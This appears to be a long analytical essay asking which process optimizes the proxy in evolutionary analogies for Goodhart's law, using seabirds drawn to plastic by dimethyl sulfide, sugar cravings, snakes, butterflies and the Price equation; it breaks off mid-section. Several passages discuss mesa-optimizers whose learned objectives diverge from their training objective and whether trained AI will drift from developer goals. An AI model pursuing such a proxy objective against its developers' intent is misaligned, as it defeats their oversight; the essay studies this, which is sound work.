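# Which process optimizes the proxy? Natural selection, the organism and the trained policy in evolutionary analogies for Goodhart's law

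## The misleading smell and the question it raises

According to Goodhart's law, a quantity that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once something optimizes the quantity. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy, and writers on public policy and computing have since extended it well beyond money. In AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their developers want, the law describes a familiar failure of training. Developers train a model to score well on a stand-in for what they want, and past some point the score keeps rising while the thing they want stops improving.

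Alignment writers often explain Goodhart's law with animal examples. A seabird follows a smell that used to lead to food and swallows plastic. People inherit a taste for sugar from ancestors who rarely found much of it, and fall ill now that it is plentiful. The training algorithm is the obvious candidate for the optimizer in a training run, but the animal examples have no obvious counterpart. The optimizer might be natural selection, the animal, another party that shapes the smell or taste, or nothing at all. What we can learn about the model from these examples depends on the answer, because a lesson about one kind of process need not hold for another.

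### Plastic that smells of food

Dimethyl sulfide, or DMS, is a sulfur compound that escapes from algae when krill and other small animals eat them. To a petrel, which eats krill, the smell marks a place where krill are feeding. A press release from the University of California, Davis, *Why Do Seabirds Eat Plastic?*, compares the smell to a dinner bell. The cue seems to be a good one. *Natural dimethyl sulfide gradients would lead marine predators to higher prey biomass* (Owen, Saeki and colleagues, 2021) states its conclusion in its title. Liu, Benitez-Paez and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned dimethyl sulphide (DMS) for the North Atlantic (2002–2024)*, see strong evidence that procellariiform seabirds, the order of albatrosses, petrels and shearwaters, steer by DMS on long flights. They add that existing DMS data are poorly suited to testing how the birds do so.

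Savoca, Wohlfeil and colleagues (2016), in *Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical for olfactory foraging seabirds*, tested whether drifting plastic picks up the same smell by leaving plastic in the sea for three weeks. According to The Wildlife Society's *The smell of marine plastic may attract seabirds*, every sample gave off DMS at concentrations that seabirds can detect.

For the other half of the study, Savoca and colleagues took published records of plastic ingestion for 13,350 birds of 25 species and sorted the species by whether they respond to DMS. The responsive species ate plastic about five times as often as the others (the UC Davis release gives "nearly six"). David M. Larson, who summarized the work for *Bird Observer*, counts 55 source studies and says the analysis was extended to 62 species. Few of the added species had been tested for their response to smells,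 so the researchers used nesting habit instead, because burrow nesters tend to respond to DMS and surface nesters tend not to. Burrow nesters ate plastic about three times as often as surface nesters. Savoca and colleagues concluded that plastic creates an "olfactory trap".

The chemical finding has held up better than the species comparison. In *Comment on "Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical for olfactory foraging seabirds"*, Dell'Ariccia, Phillips and colleagues (2017) accepted that plastic can acquire a DMS signature and called that result important, but they disputed how Savoca and colleagues had classified the species. By their count, Savoca and colleagues had labelled three species as responsive even though earlier tests had shown that they were not, and had labelled nine more as responsive or unresponsive without any DMS test. Twelve doubtful labels are a lot for an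 analysis of this size. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues expected corrected labels to change the result, though they did not report a rerun. They also objected that Savoca and colleagues had dropped the diving petrels, which nest in burrows and do not respond to DMS, from the nesting analysis because they did not fit the pattern.

Even with accurate labels, ancestry would confound the comparison. All but one of the surface nesters are albatrosses or belong to the fulmar group, so comparing nesting habits in effect compares two branches of the family tree that differ in much besides smell. Albatross guts retain plastic differently from petrel guts, and a stomach count reflects how long plastic stays as well as how often a bird swallows it. Burrow nesters are also small, so they eat smaller things. Currents sweep plankton and plastic into the same fronts and eddies, so a bird that hunts where prey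 is dense will meet plastic there whatever the plastic smells of.

The comment's most telling evidence comes from prions, small petrels, some of which filter their food from the water. Among four prion species from the same region and period, plastic turned up in 69% of thin-billed prions, which have no filter, and in 59%, 52% and 30% of the other three, in order of increasingly specialized filtering. Thin-billed prions are also among the species that had not responded to DMS. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues took this, along with petrels' strong colour preferences in the plastic they eat, to mean that a bird may use smell to find the right patch of ocean and sight to choose what it swallows.

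Short-tailed shearwaters offer similar but weaker evidence. *Alterations in characteristics of plastic ingestion and decreasing body condition* (2025) cites surveys that found plastic in 96% and 100% of the young birds examined, and Dell'Ariccia and colleagues list the species among those that do not respond to DMS. But the abstract they base this on reported responses that were "much less robust" than those to other odours, which does not mean the birds failed to respond. The 2025 paper still gives DMS as a likely reason why some seabirds mistake plastic for food.

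Larger surveys have strengthened the worry about ancestry. *Ecological drivers of marine debris ingestion in Procellariiform seabirds*, which covered 1,734 birds of 51 species, traced differences between species to taxonomy, diet, foraging ecology and overlap with polluted waters. In *Frequency of plastic occurrence varies across phylogeny but not ecology in seabirds*, Avery-Gomm, Potapova and colleagues (2026) used records from 1960 to 2024 in a *Global seabird plastic ingestion database*. The two studies disagree about ecology, but both found that relatedness matters, which weakens any simple contrast between birds that track DMS and birds that do not.

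*Odors from marine plastic debris elicit foraging behavior in sea turtles* (Pfaller, Goforth and colleagues, 2020) tested directly whether the smell of plastic changes what an animal does, which none of the seabird work did. The researchers piped smells into the air of a test arena holding captive-reared loggerhead turtles about five months old. Each of the 15 turtles met four smells in random order: deionized water, turtle food made with fish and shrimp meal, a clean plastic bottle cut into pieces, and a bottle that had spent five weeks in the sea gathering marine growth. For four minutes the researchers timed how long the turtle held its nostrils out of the water, which they took to be the start of foraging. The turtles held their nostrils out more than three times as long for food and fouled plastic as for water and clean plastic. The test found no difference between food and fouled plastic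 (p = 1.0), although with 13 or 14 turtles per smell it could have missed a modest one.

This is good evidence about sniffing, but the experiment did not measure eating. Kenneth Lohmann, one of the researchers, nevertheless told UNC-Chapel Hill, in *Why do sea turtles eat ocean plastics?* (2020), that it was the first demonstration that the odour of ocean plastic "causes animals to eat" it. The experiment also did not identify the compound that the turtles smelled; DMS is only one possibility. Amy Siuda, a marine scientist outside the team, said in Air & Space Magazine's *Sea Turtles Might Be Eating Old Plastic Because It Smells Like Shrimp* that a drifting fishing net might well smell strongly enough to attract turtles on the open ocean, but asked whether a piece small enough to swallow would, and from how far away. Because the pellets were the turtles' own food, the experiment cannot show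 whether the response was inherited or learned, which matters for the question of what optimizes.

If the missing step did occur, a petrel would smell DMS, turn towards it and swallow a scrap of plastic that it would otherwise have missed. The popular story would then be true, but it would still leave open what had done the optimizing and what had been optimized.

### Goals, proxies and cues

A *goal* is the standard that ultimately matters for a process, such as reproduction or what a model's developers want. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that correlates with the goal and stands in for it. A *cue* is a feature of the world, such as a smell, that an animal responds to and that used to indicate something useful. To *optimize* a proxy is to compare alternatives and favour those that score higher on it. Some views in later sections dispute this working definition of optimizing.

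DMS in the air is a cue. It becomes a proxy only if some process ranks alternatives by it, and whether any process does so is disputed. A proxy can also exist without anything optimizing it. Savoca and colleagues used burrow nesting as a proxy for response to DMS, and if their critics are right, it was a poor one. But their use of it had no effect on where petrels nested, so the errors were the ordinary errors of an imperfect measure.

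In biology, *fitness* is the expected contribution of a type of organism to later generations. Because fitness is a property of types, one petrel's death from plastic doesn't lower it, but a type of petrel that dies this way more often than its rivals has lower fitness, other things being equal. In machine learning, a *policy* is a trained model viewed as a rule for choosing actions or outputs. A *reward model* is a learned function that scores a policy's outputs as a stand-in for human judgement, so that developers can train the policy on those scores.

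### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart wrote that a pattern seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) that this covers at least four mechanisms, which he named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) gave simple models of these mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In these models, a regulator wants states of the world with a high goal value $G$ but can see only a metric $M$, and permits only states where $M$ is at least some threshold $c$. A higher $c$ puts more pressure on the proxy $M$.

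*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. The model is

$$M = G + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \text{normal}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

A state with a high $M$ probably has both a high $G$ and positive noise. If $G$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise is also normal with mean zero and independent of $G$, then the expected goal value at $M = m$ is $\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,m$. For high scores this is less than $m$, but it still rises with $m$, so picking the highest score remains the right choice. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person would probably lose to the best player, who is 6′3″.

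*Extremal* Goodhart appears when selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a. \end{cases}$$

If $y$ lies far below $x$, the goal value drops as soon as selection pushes the proxy past $a$. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. The trend among ordinary players would not have revealed this. Manheim and Garrabrant add a second cause of the same failure. The relationship never changes, but the regulator's simplified model of it was accurate only within the range of past observations.

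In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator acts on the metric instead of selecting by it. In the simplest model, the regulator sets $M$ to a chosen value in one step and $G$ does not change. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises them without teaching the students anything. Garrabrant distinguishes this variant from the others by the fact that it disappears if one only selects cases where the proxy is already high.

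*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second agent with a goal of its own. One of the models, with subscripts for regulator and agent, is

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X.$$

Here $X$ is a component of the regulator's metric that is unrelated to the regulator's goal. The agent knows the regulator's metric and selects states with a high $M_A$. If $X$ is noise centred on zero, $M_A$ is uncorrelated with the agent's goal, $G_A$, over all states, because $X$ is negative as often as positive. But the regulator keeps only states with a high $M_R$, and in those $X$ tends to be positive. The regulator's selection therefore makes $M_A$ correlate with $G_A$ among the states it keeps.

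*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply on the same forum, objects that regressional Goodhart is not a Goodhart effect, since an imperfect measure that stays exactly as imperfect under pressure has not collapsed. The objection is fair against Goodhart's wording, and it makes clear that in the interesting cases the pressure itself must make the proxy worse. The same post calls the adversarial category too broad and notes that it depends on agents, while the other categories are statistical. Manheim answered that all failures among several agents are ultimately single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

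All four variants presuppose an optimizer. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, through optimization, of the relationship between a proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends". A regulator has intentions, but natural selection doesn't, and a petrel probably intends nothing beyond getting food. In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant count evolutionary selection as a form of selection pressure in which the states selected in one generation affect which states are likely in the next, but they don't say what metric it would use. Their taxonomy classifies the ways a proxy can fail, but to find out what made it fail, a reader has to look at each example separately.

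### Two sentences about sugar

Garrabrant's biological example of extremal Goodhart shows how easy it is to lose track of which process is optimizing. In the first of its two sentences, humans evolve to like sugars because sugars were correlated with nutrition and survival in the ancestral environment, which had less sugar. The second sentence reads, "Humans then optimize for sugars, have way too much, and become less healthy."

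"Humans" is the grammatical subject both times, which hides a change of process. We can see the change by asking what each process scores and which alternatives it compares.

The process behind the first sentence is natural selection. It compares inherited variants, such as people with a stronger or weaker taste for sweet things, and the score is how many descendants each variant leaves. The sentence can be true even if selection never scored anyone by how much sugar they ate. The second sentence is about a person choosing among foods. The score is something like how good each food tastes, and the comparison takes seconds. If sugar is a proxy that something optimizes, the optimizing happens during this choice, when natural selection is no longer involved.

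The goal also changes between the two sentences, from nutrition and survival to health. Nutrition and survival matter for selection because they affect reproduction, while health matters to the person. These goals overlap but differ, since an illness that arrives at sixty can ruin a life and barely alter the number of descendants. So the harm in the second sentence need not be a failure by the standard set in the first.

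Garrabrant follows the sugar example with a mathematical one in which a single process does all the optimizing. A proxy and a goal are correlated, and their distribution is cut off so that only points inside a large ball are possible. A sampler draws some number of points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. With a few draws, that point tends to be good on both counts, but with enormously many it sits near the edge of the ball, where the proxy is as large as the boundary allows and the goal is merely average. Increasing the number of draws breaks the correlation. The sugar example has no single quantity that plays this role. Stronger natural selection for liking sugar, greedier eaters and cheaper sugar are different changes, and each could raise consumption without the others.

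The example still illustrates extremal Goodhart, since a correlation that held at low levels of sugar failed at high ones. But a reader can go wrong by treating the two sentences as a description of one process and concluding that evolution, by optimizing a proxy, produced creatures that pursue the proxy at the expense of the goal, and that training will do the same to a model. That conclusion requires the two questions to have the same answers throughout the argument.

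The petrel raises the same questions with even less guidance from the grammar. Writers who use such cases could have any of four answers in mind, and more than one may be true of a single case:

- Natural selection optimized the proxy, by favouring over many generations the animals that responded to the cue.
- The animal optimizes the proxy, by learning or choosing, within its own life, whatever its senses mark as good.
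- Nothing optimizes the proxy: a response that once served the animal has met changed surroundings, which biologists call an evolutionary trap.
- Another party optimizes the cue, by shaping a smell, a taste or a signal until the animal responds to it.

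## The view that natural selection optimized the proxy

A petrel turns towards dimethyl sulfide without working out the link between the smell and krill each time. If petrels inherit this response, some process produced it before any living petrel hatched. Natural selection is the obvious candidate, since it acted on many petrels over many generations. On this view, the optimizing happened among ancestors that varied in how they responded to the smell, and living petrels inherit the result.

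### How selection could build in a proxy

Duncan Sabien states the view plainly in *Goodhart's Imperius*, an essay he wrote around 2017 for a class at Center for Applied Rationality workshops. His example is again the taste for sugar. Primates that liked sweet fruit survived more often than those indifferent to it, and so, Sabien writes, natural selection "turned a measure for nutrition (sweetness) into a target". He compares the later refining of sugar to teaching to the test. A test meant to pick out the hundred best maths students in a thousand works the first time, but by the tenth batch the top hundred includes students who have only become good at those questions.

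As in Garrabrant's version of the example, people exploit the proxy long after the taste evolved. Natural selection could still be the optimizer if it was already optimizing a proxy when it produced that taste.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a more careful account in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They use *base optimizer* for a training algorithm that searches among possible models, and *base objective* for the standard it uses to score them. Sometimes the model it finds is itself an optimizer, which searches among plans or outputs for those that do well by its own objective. They call such a model a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. In their evolutionary example, natural selection is, to a first approximation, a base optimizer whose objective is inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's effects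 on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. Selection produced human brains, which pursue food, company and mates and rarely consider the spread of their genes.

They use *proxy alignment* for the case where the mesa-objective stands in for the base objective and the two rise together in training. Their general condition is that some factor $X$ raises both. Suppose a petrel seeks the strongest smell of DMS it can find. Then $X$ is being over a patch of feeding krill, which strengthens the smell and also provides food for the bird's chicks, so following the smell helps it raise offspring. Plastic can also smell of DMS, so the bird can find the smell without $X$.

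Hubinger and colleagues argue that selection favored a proxy because it saves the animal work. If humans cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to reason that stubbing its toe would slightly lower its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which is slower than feeling pain. Early humans also couldn't learn from their senses that DNA existed, so a direct concern for genes would have required an inborn model of genetics. An inborn interest in food can be simpler because animals can see and smell food. On this account, selection did the difficult part of the calculation in advance, so the animal needs only a simple rule, such as "go where it smells like this".

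Selection may also have been unable to do better. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things score equally well, and they behave differently only when someone paints the doors blue. Similarly, before there was plastic in the sea, a petrel drawn to any DMS and a petrel drawn only to DMS from krill would have eaten the same food and raised equally many chicks, so no amount of selection could have favoured the more discriminating bird.

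This is the best case for the view, and it explains a good deal about why animals rely on cues that can fail. But Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the analogy to "live up to intense scrutiny", as they put it in a footnote, and their own formula puts the proxy somewhere else:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

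Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, or by analogy the animal's inherited make-up, and $\pi_\theta$ is the resulting behaviour. The base optimizer picks $\theta$ by how well the behaviour does on $O_{\text{base}}$. The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ appears only in the right-hand equation, where the animal picks its behaviour. If the smell is the mesa-objective, then the bird maximizes smell, and selection gave the bird that proxy by maximizing offspring, without ever ranking anything by smell.

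### Goals and proxies at nested levels

Perhaps one process's proxy is another process's goal, and selection optimizes the smell indirectly. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, offer the most general version of this idea. They describe every case of what they call proxy failure in the same four terms. A *regulator* has a *goal* and rewards or selects *agents* according to a *proxy* for that goal. In 1902, Hanoi's French officials wanted fewer rats, so they paid for dead ones, and when the corpses became a nuisance they paid for tails instead. Soon people saw live rats without tails in the city, and some residents bred rats to harvest the tails. The officials were the regulator, a smaller rat population was the goal, the people selling tails were the agents, and the tails were the proxy.

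In John and colleagues' scheme, nobody needs to intend anything. The regulator can be a market, a population of choosy peahens or a circuit in the brain, and the agents can be entirely passive. They argue that if the regulator's feedback depends on the proxy, and the system is complicated enough to contain ways of raising the proxy without serving the goal, selection or reward will eventually favor those ways. They concede that nobody has rigorously tested the claim that more complicated systems fail more often.

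Regulators can be nested, with each level's proxy serving as the goal of the level below. In an example from John and colleagues, a company seeking profit judges its sales department by revenue. The department then judges its staff by the number of telephone calls they make, and the staff cut calls short to fit in more. John and colleagues extend the pattern to living things. At the top, natural selection regulates organisms by how well they pass on their genetic material. Below that are finding food, escaping predators and attracting mates, which matter only because they contribute to the goal above, and each of these has its own cues and signals beneath it. For a petrel, reproduction would be at the top, food below it, and the smell of DMS below food.

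They also insist that a claim of proxy failure holds only relative to a stated regulator's goal. The sweetener aspartame, for example, binds to the receptor for sweetness and tastes about two hundred times as sweet as sugar. If the goal is to find energy-rich food, the receptor has failed, but a dieter who wants the taste without the calories succeeds because of that failure. Anyone who says that a petrel's response to DMS has failed must therefore say whose standard they are using. One swallowed scrap is a failure by the standard of the bird's nutrition, but whether the response fails by the standard of selection depends on how birds with it fare against birds without it, counting every krill swarm the smell has led them to.

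The nested scheme describes well how an animal's many aims fit together, but it gives less support to the view that selection optimized the smell. John and colleagues say that regulators need proxies because they cannot observe the goal directly, cannot foresee every consequence and must rank their options somehow. A Hanoi official and a bird both face those limits. Selection doesn't face the first, because the number of chicks a petrel raises affects the next generation whether or not anyone observes it. John and colleagues themselves describe selection at the top level as working by reproduction itself, which is the goal, with proxies beginning one level down.

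Elsewhere in their argument, John and colleagues usually treat selection as a limit on proxy failure. A firm whose departments pursue useless numbers goes bankrupt, so market competition limits proxy failure within the firms that survive. They expect natural selection to limit it in animals in the same way, including in signalling between mates, but say the idea needs much more theoretical and empirical work.

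### What selection scores

George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, found an equation that separates selection from everything else that changes a population. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, derives it using each parent's relative share of the offspring. With plain offspring counts it reads

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

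Here $z$ is the value of a trait in a parent, $w$ is the number of offspring the parent leaves, and $\bar w$ is the average of $w$. The covariance term is the effect of selection. The other term covers differences $\Delta z$ between parents and their offspring.

Let $z$ be 1 for a petrel that follows the smell and 0 for one that doesn't, so that the average of $z$ is the followers' share of the population, $p$. Suppose also that each chick copies one parent exactly. The last term then disappears and leaves

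$$\Delta p = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

In an invented example, half the population follows the smell. Followers leave 2.2 offspring on average and the others leave 1.8, so $\bar w$ is 2.0. The covariance is the average of $w$ times $z$, which is 1.1, minus the product of their averages, which is 1.0. Dividing the resulting 0.1 by 2.0 gives 0.05, so the followers' share of the population rises by 5 percentage points. Counting offspring gives the same result. If 100 followers leave 220 offspring and 100 others leave 180, followers make up 220 of the 400 offspring, or 55%.

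Then plastic arrives. Following the smell now costs more than it brings in, and followers leave 1.6 offspring while the others still leave 1.8.

| | Followers' share at the start | Followers' offspring | Others' offspring | Average | Covariance | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before plastic | 50% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.00 | +0.100 | +5.0 points |
| After plastic | 55% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.69 | −0.050 | −2.9 points |

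Fitness was the number of offspring in both generations. The smell affected selection only through its covariance with that number, so selection changed direction as soon as the covariance changed sign.

A process that optimized smell-following would have kept increasing it even when it led petrels to eat plastic. A breeder could do this by keeping whichever petrels turn most readily towards DMS and feeding them well enough to breed. In the aviary, a bird would leave offspring *because* it follows the smell, so the covariance would stay positive and followers would keep increasing however much plastic they swallowed. The breeder would fully meet the working definition of optimizing a proxy, and Goodhart's law would describe what goes wrong in the aviary. At sea, by the next generation, natural selection would be working against the response.

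The breeder would also favour an ever keener sense of smell, whereas natural selection favours a keener one only while it brings more offspring. That stops when the added harm from wasted flights or swallowed rubbish cancels the benefit of the added food.

A defender of the view can reply that for most of history, selection for offspring and selection for following the smell would have favored the same organisms, so it is harmless to say that selection optimized the smell. That is fair as a description of the past, but Goodhart's law concerns cases where the proxy stops tracking the goal. In those cases, selection for offspring acts against following the smell, while selection for following the smell still favors it.

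### A cue that selection corrected and a trap that it built

Something like the case in the second row of the table has happened to snakes in Australia. People brought cane toads there in 1935. The toads look like prey to snakes that hunt frogs, but their poison can kill a snake that eats one. In *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, Phillips and Shine (2006) compared red-bellied black snakes from places with and without toads. Snakes from places with toads were less inclined to eat toads and more resistant to the toxin.

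Phillips and Shine tested whether learning could explain the difference in diet and whether earlier exposure could explain the resistance. They could not teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toxic prey, and repeated small doses of toxin did not make snakes more resistant. They concluded that the snakes had evolved, in fewer than 23 generations. Their evidence for inheritance is indirect, because it rests on ruling out the alternatives, and the populations might have differed somewhat before the toads came. Still, both differences are in the direction expected from selection. Selection favoured any change that left more young snakes, whether it altered how snakes responded to toads or, like the added resistance, made toads less deadly to them.

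This kind of correction is slow. If the petrels' figures after the arrival of plastic held for 23 generations, followers would fall from 55% of the population to about 7.5%, and many birds would swallow plastic in the meantime. Petrels live long and start breeding late, and plastic has been common at sea for less than a century, so selection has had little time to act on them.

Edith's checkerspot, an American butterfly, had the opposite history. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) draws on decades of observations of one isolated population. Its caterpillars traditionally fed on a small native plant, *Collinsia parviflora*. Cattle ranching had brought in a European plantain, and the caterpillars survived better on it from the start. The females evolved a preference for laying their eggs on the plantain, until the population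 had abandoned *Collinsia* altogether. After the cattle left in 2005, grass grew up around the plantain and cooled the caterpillars, which need warmth, and the population died out. Singer and Parmesan found no butterflies there from 2008 to 2012. In 2013 and 2014 new butterflies colonized the site and fed only on *Collinsia*.

In each generation, females that preferred plantain left more offspring, and the preference spread as Price's equation would predict. But further selection for plantain ended the use of *Collinsia*, which grew in drier spots that the grass did not overrun. Singer and Parmesan judged that the population could have survived if some females had kept using *Collinsia*.

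This case comes closer than the petrels to one where selection itself over-optimized a proxy. If the goal is the population's survival over many decades, the number of offspring in the next generation was a good proxy for a while, and selection optimized it to the point of extinction. But John and colleagues' rule applies here. Survival over decades is a goal that biologists or conservationists bring to the case, and no regulator in the meadow was working towards it. The proxy that selection over-optimized was also the number of offspring, and the plantain was only a means to it.

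The two studies bear on an exchange below Sabien's essay. A reader objected that people function fairly well, which suggests that most of their inherited proxies still work, and asked for a rough ratio of good proxies to bad. Sabien replied that evolution leaves little margin, so brains that were barely adequate for the ancestral world can go wrong after a modest change. The snake study favours the reader's view and the butterfly study favours Sabien's, but one species on each side isn't enough to estimate a ratio, and neither Sabien nor the reader offered one.

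### Whether fitness is the target

The argument so far has assumed that if selection has a target, it is fitness. Kaj Sotala (2023) denies this in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Sotala imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 carry one light and one dark, and 16 carry two dark. All of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third look light enough to breed. If each chosen moth passes on 100 gene copies, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark variant from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses are 45 and 32.5, and the light variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%.

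Sotala argues that it would be odd to say this breeder was optimizing the moths' fitness. The breeder was optimizing lightness, and the fitness figures measure how strongly. The arithmetic would be the same if birds had eaten the darker moths. Sotala concludes that selection in nature also optimizes particular traits, and that it keeps changing which ones. For example, factory soot made dark peppered moths better hidden than light ones, and cleaner air reversed the advantage. Some bacteria evolve a toxin together with its antidote, then lose the toxin once every survivor is immune. Once nobody makes the toxin, they lose the antidote too, which leaves them vulnerable to the toxin again.

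If the target is whatever trait selection currently favours, then selection did optimize the petrel's tendency to follow the smell, as the view claims. But then the smell wasn't a proxy for anything. A petrel that follows DMS to a piece of plastic is doing exactly what selection favoured, so it hasn't missed any target.

A commenter who accepted most of Sotala's biology rejected the inference from a breeder selecting moths to birds doing so. The commenter argued that a breeder can pick a colour at random and then arrange for moths of that colour to breed, whereas in nature the surroundings are what vary at random, and they determine which colour is favoured. If moths turn lighter whenever light moths survive better, and darker whenever dark moths do, then survival and reproduction are closer to being the target of selection than any colour is.

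The commenter has the stronger argument here. A single rule, "more offspring", accounts for both the rise of 5 points and the fall of 2.9 in the petrel figures. A rule about smell-following has to reverse between the two, and only the offspring explain why it reversed when it did. Sotala is right, however, that nature has no fixed fitness score like the objective a programmer writes down, and that what counts as fit depends on the surroundings, including what other organisms are doing.

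Sotala's larger purpose was to challenge the argument that because evolution optimized humans for fitness and humans now use contraception, a trained AI will likewise abandon what its developers trained it for. Sotala answered that selection gave people many desires, including a desire for children, and that people still have these desires. Limiting the number of children is also not new. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births recorded during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. The commenter replied that the old desires persist but now have different effects, and that this is enough to support the worry about AI.

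In reply, Sotala distinguished two claims. Sotala accepts the weaker one, that behaviour persists after circumstances change, so we can't assume it will still serve the purpose it once did. Sotala rejects the stronger one, that evolution's record gives good reason to expect behaviour to change beyond recognition. The petrel example supports only the weaker claim, and supports it equally well whether or not selection ever optimized a proxy.

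### Whether selection optimizes anything

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, has a more basic doubt. His book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two ways in which biologists attribute agency. They often treat an organism as if it had aims, as when they say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself. They sometimes treat selection itself as if it were choosing among designs. According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha thinks that biologists have good grounds for treating organisms as agents, but that treating selection as one often leads to confusion.

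One reason is that selection doesn't reliably increase a population's average fitness. Biologists often picture a population moving uphill on a landscape where height stands for fitness. In the chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, Okasha argues that populations climb only under particular conditions, and that even then they seldom take the steepest route. In Gardner's illustration, each animal does better by being a little more selfish, so selection makes the population more selfish, and every animal then suffers from its neighbours' selfishness. Average fitness falls even though selection favours the fitter animals in every generation.

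Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" equates the increase in average fitness due to selection with the genetic variance in fitness, which can't be negative. But the theorem covers only the change due to selection, so average fitness can still fall. In the petrel example, selection raises average offspring from 2.00 to 2.02 in the first generation, an increase of 1%, which matches the variance in relative fitness of 0.01. Plastic then cuts the average for the same mix of birds to 1.69, and selection raises it to about 1.70. The theorem applies only to the two small rises. Fisher classed drops like the one from 2.02 to 1.69 as "deterioration of the environment", along with the harm that selfish animals do to one another. Okasha thinks the theorem shows selection to be an optimizer only in a weak sense, because it sets so much aside. Wilson quotes him as saying that adaptationism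 must rest "on empirical rather than theoretical grounds".

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, replied that Okasha had missed the point of the theorem, which is to identify what is being adapted and for what end. What is being adapted is the individual organism, and the end is its own fitness, or its inclusive fitness where relatives affect one another. Biologists need this to work out what the best version of a trait would be, and so to make testable predictions. The theorem was never meant to predict perfect adaptation, because, as Gardner points out, a trait can have an optimum without having reached it.

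This is a good defence of treating organisms as if they had goals. But Okasha largely accepts that practice, and Gardner also treats the organism as the agent. Neither supports the picture of selection as a chooser that works from a proxy. Some of the disagreement is also about words. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch separates four meanings of "fitness maximization" and remarks that population geneticists distrust the notion while biologists in other fields continue to use it.

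The working definition of optimizing requires less than any theorem about maximization. Selection meets this definition, with offspring number as the score, even in Gardner's population of increasingly selfish animals. Okasha's doubts do count against inferring from this that selection must have made petrels good at reproducing in general, or that petrels would have evolved to use a better cue if one had been available.

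### Offspring number as a noisy sample

Selection does rely on a proxy in one respect. Fitness is the *expected* number of offspring, while the $w$ in Price's equation is the number that an organism actually leaves. A storm can drown the fittest petrel in a colony before it breeds. The actual number is therefore fitness plus noise, which is the relation between proxy and goal in regressional Goodhart.

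The amount of noise depends on the size of the population. In the petrel example before plastic, followers have 2.2 expected offspring and the others have 1.8. If each bird's actual number of offspring varies around its expectation according to a Poisson distribution, then with ten birds of each type, the followers will leave fewer offspring than the others in roughly one generation in four, and the worse response will spread. With a hundred of each type, this happens in about one generation in fifty, and with a thousand of each, it almost never happens.

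Many biologists call the chance part of the change *genetic drift* and reserve "selection" for the part that follows from expected differences, so they would not call this a fault in selection. By that definition, even this proxy does not exist. If "selection" covers both parts, the proxy exists, but the fault is mild, because the number of chicks is still the best available guide to fitness and becomes more reliable as the population grows.

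## The view that the animal optimizes the proxy

On this view, the animal is the optimizer, and the proxy is whatever signal its senses and brain use to tell better from worse. Natural selection ranks petrels by how many offspring they leave, so if anything ranks directions of flight by smell, it is the petrel, during its own life. The people in Garrabrant's second sentence about sugar likewise choose their food by taste.

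An animal can optimize a proxy without any notion of fitness. It only needs a signal that is higher for some options than for others, and a tendency to choose the higher ones. John and colleagues argue that consistent choice requires something like this signal. If a bird prefers krill to squid, squid to jellyfish, and krill to jellyfish, one number per food can express its whole ranking.

Like the Hanoi officials, an animal cannot observe its goal directly. *Learning and evolution* points out that the senses supply a huge amount of information, but that this information reflects only very indirectly how well an individual is doing. Evolution may be able to turn some of that information into reinforcement signals that the individual generates for itself.

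Consistent choices don't prove that a brain contains such a signal, though. John and colleagues allow for implicit proxies that researchers must infer from the choices, and by that standard any consistent chooser is optimizing something. Better evidence comes from cases where the signal diverges from the goal and the animal follows the signal. Such cases exist both for guiding behavior in the moment and for learning over a lifetime, two processes that work quite differently.

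### Steering by a smell

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* steers by chemicals without a brain. It swims in a fairly straight run for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a new random direction. Receptors on its surface bind an attractant, and slower chemical changes inside the cell record how much was bound a few seconds earlier. When the current amount exceeds the recorded one, the cell tumbles less often, so runs up the gradient last longer than runs down it.

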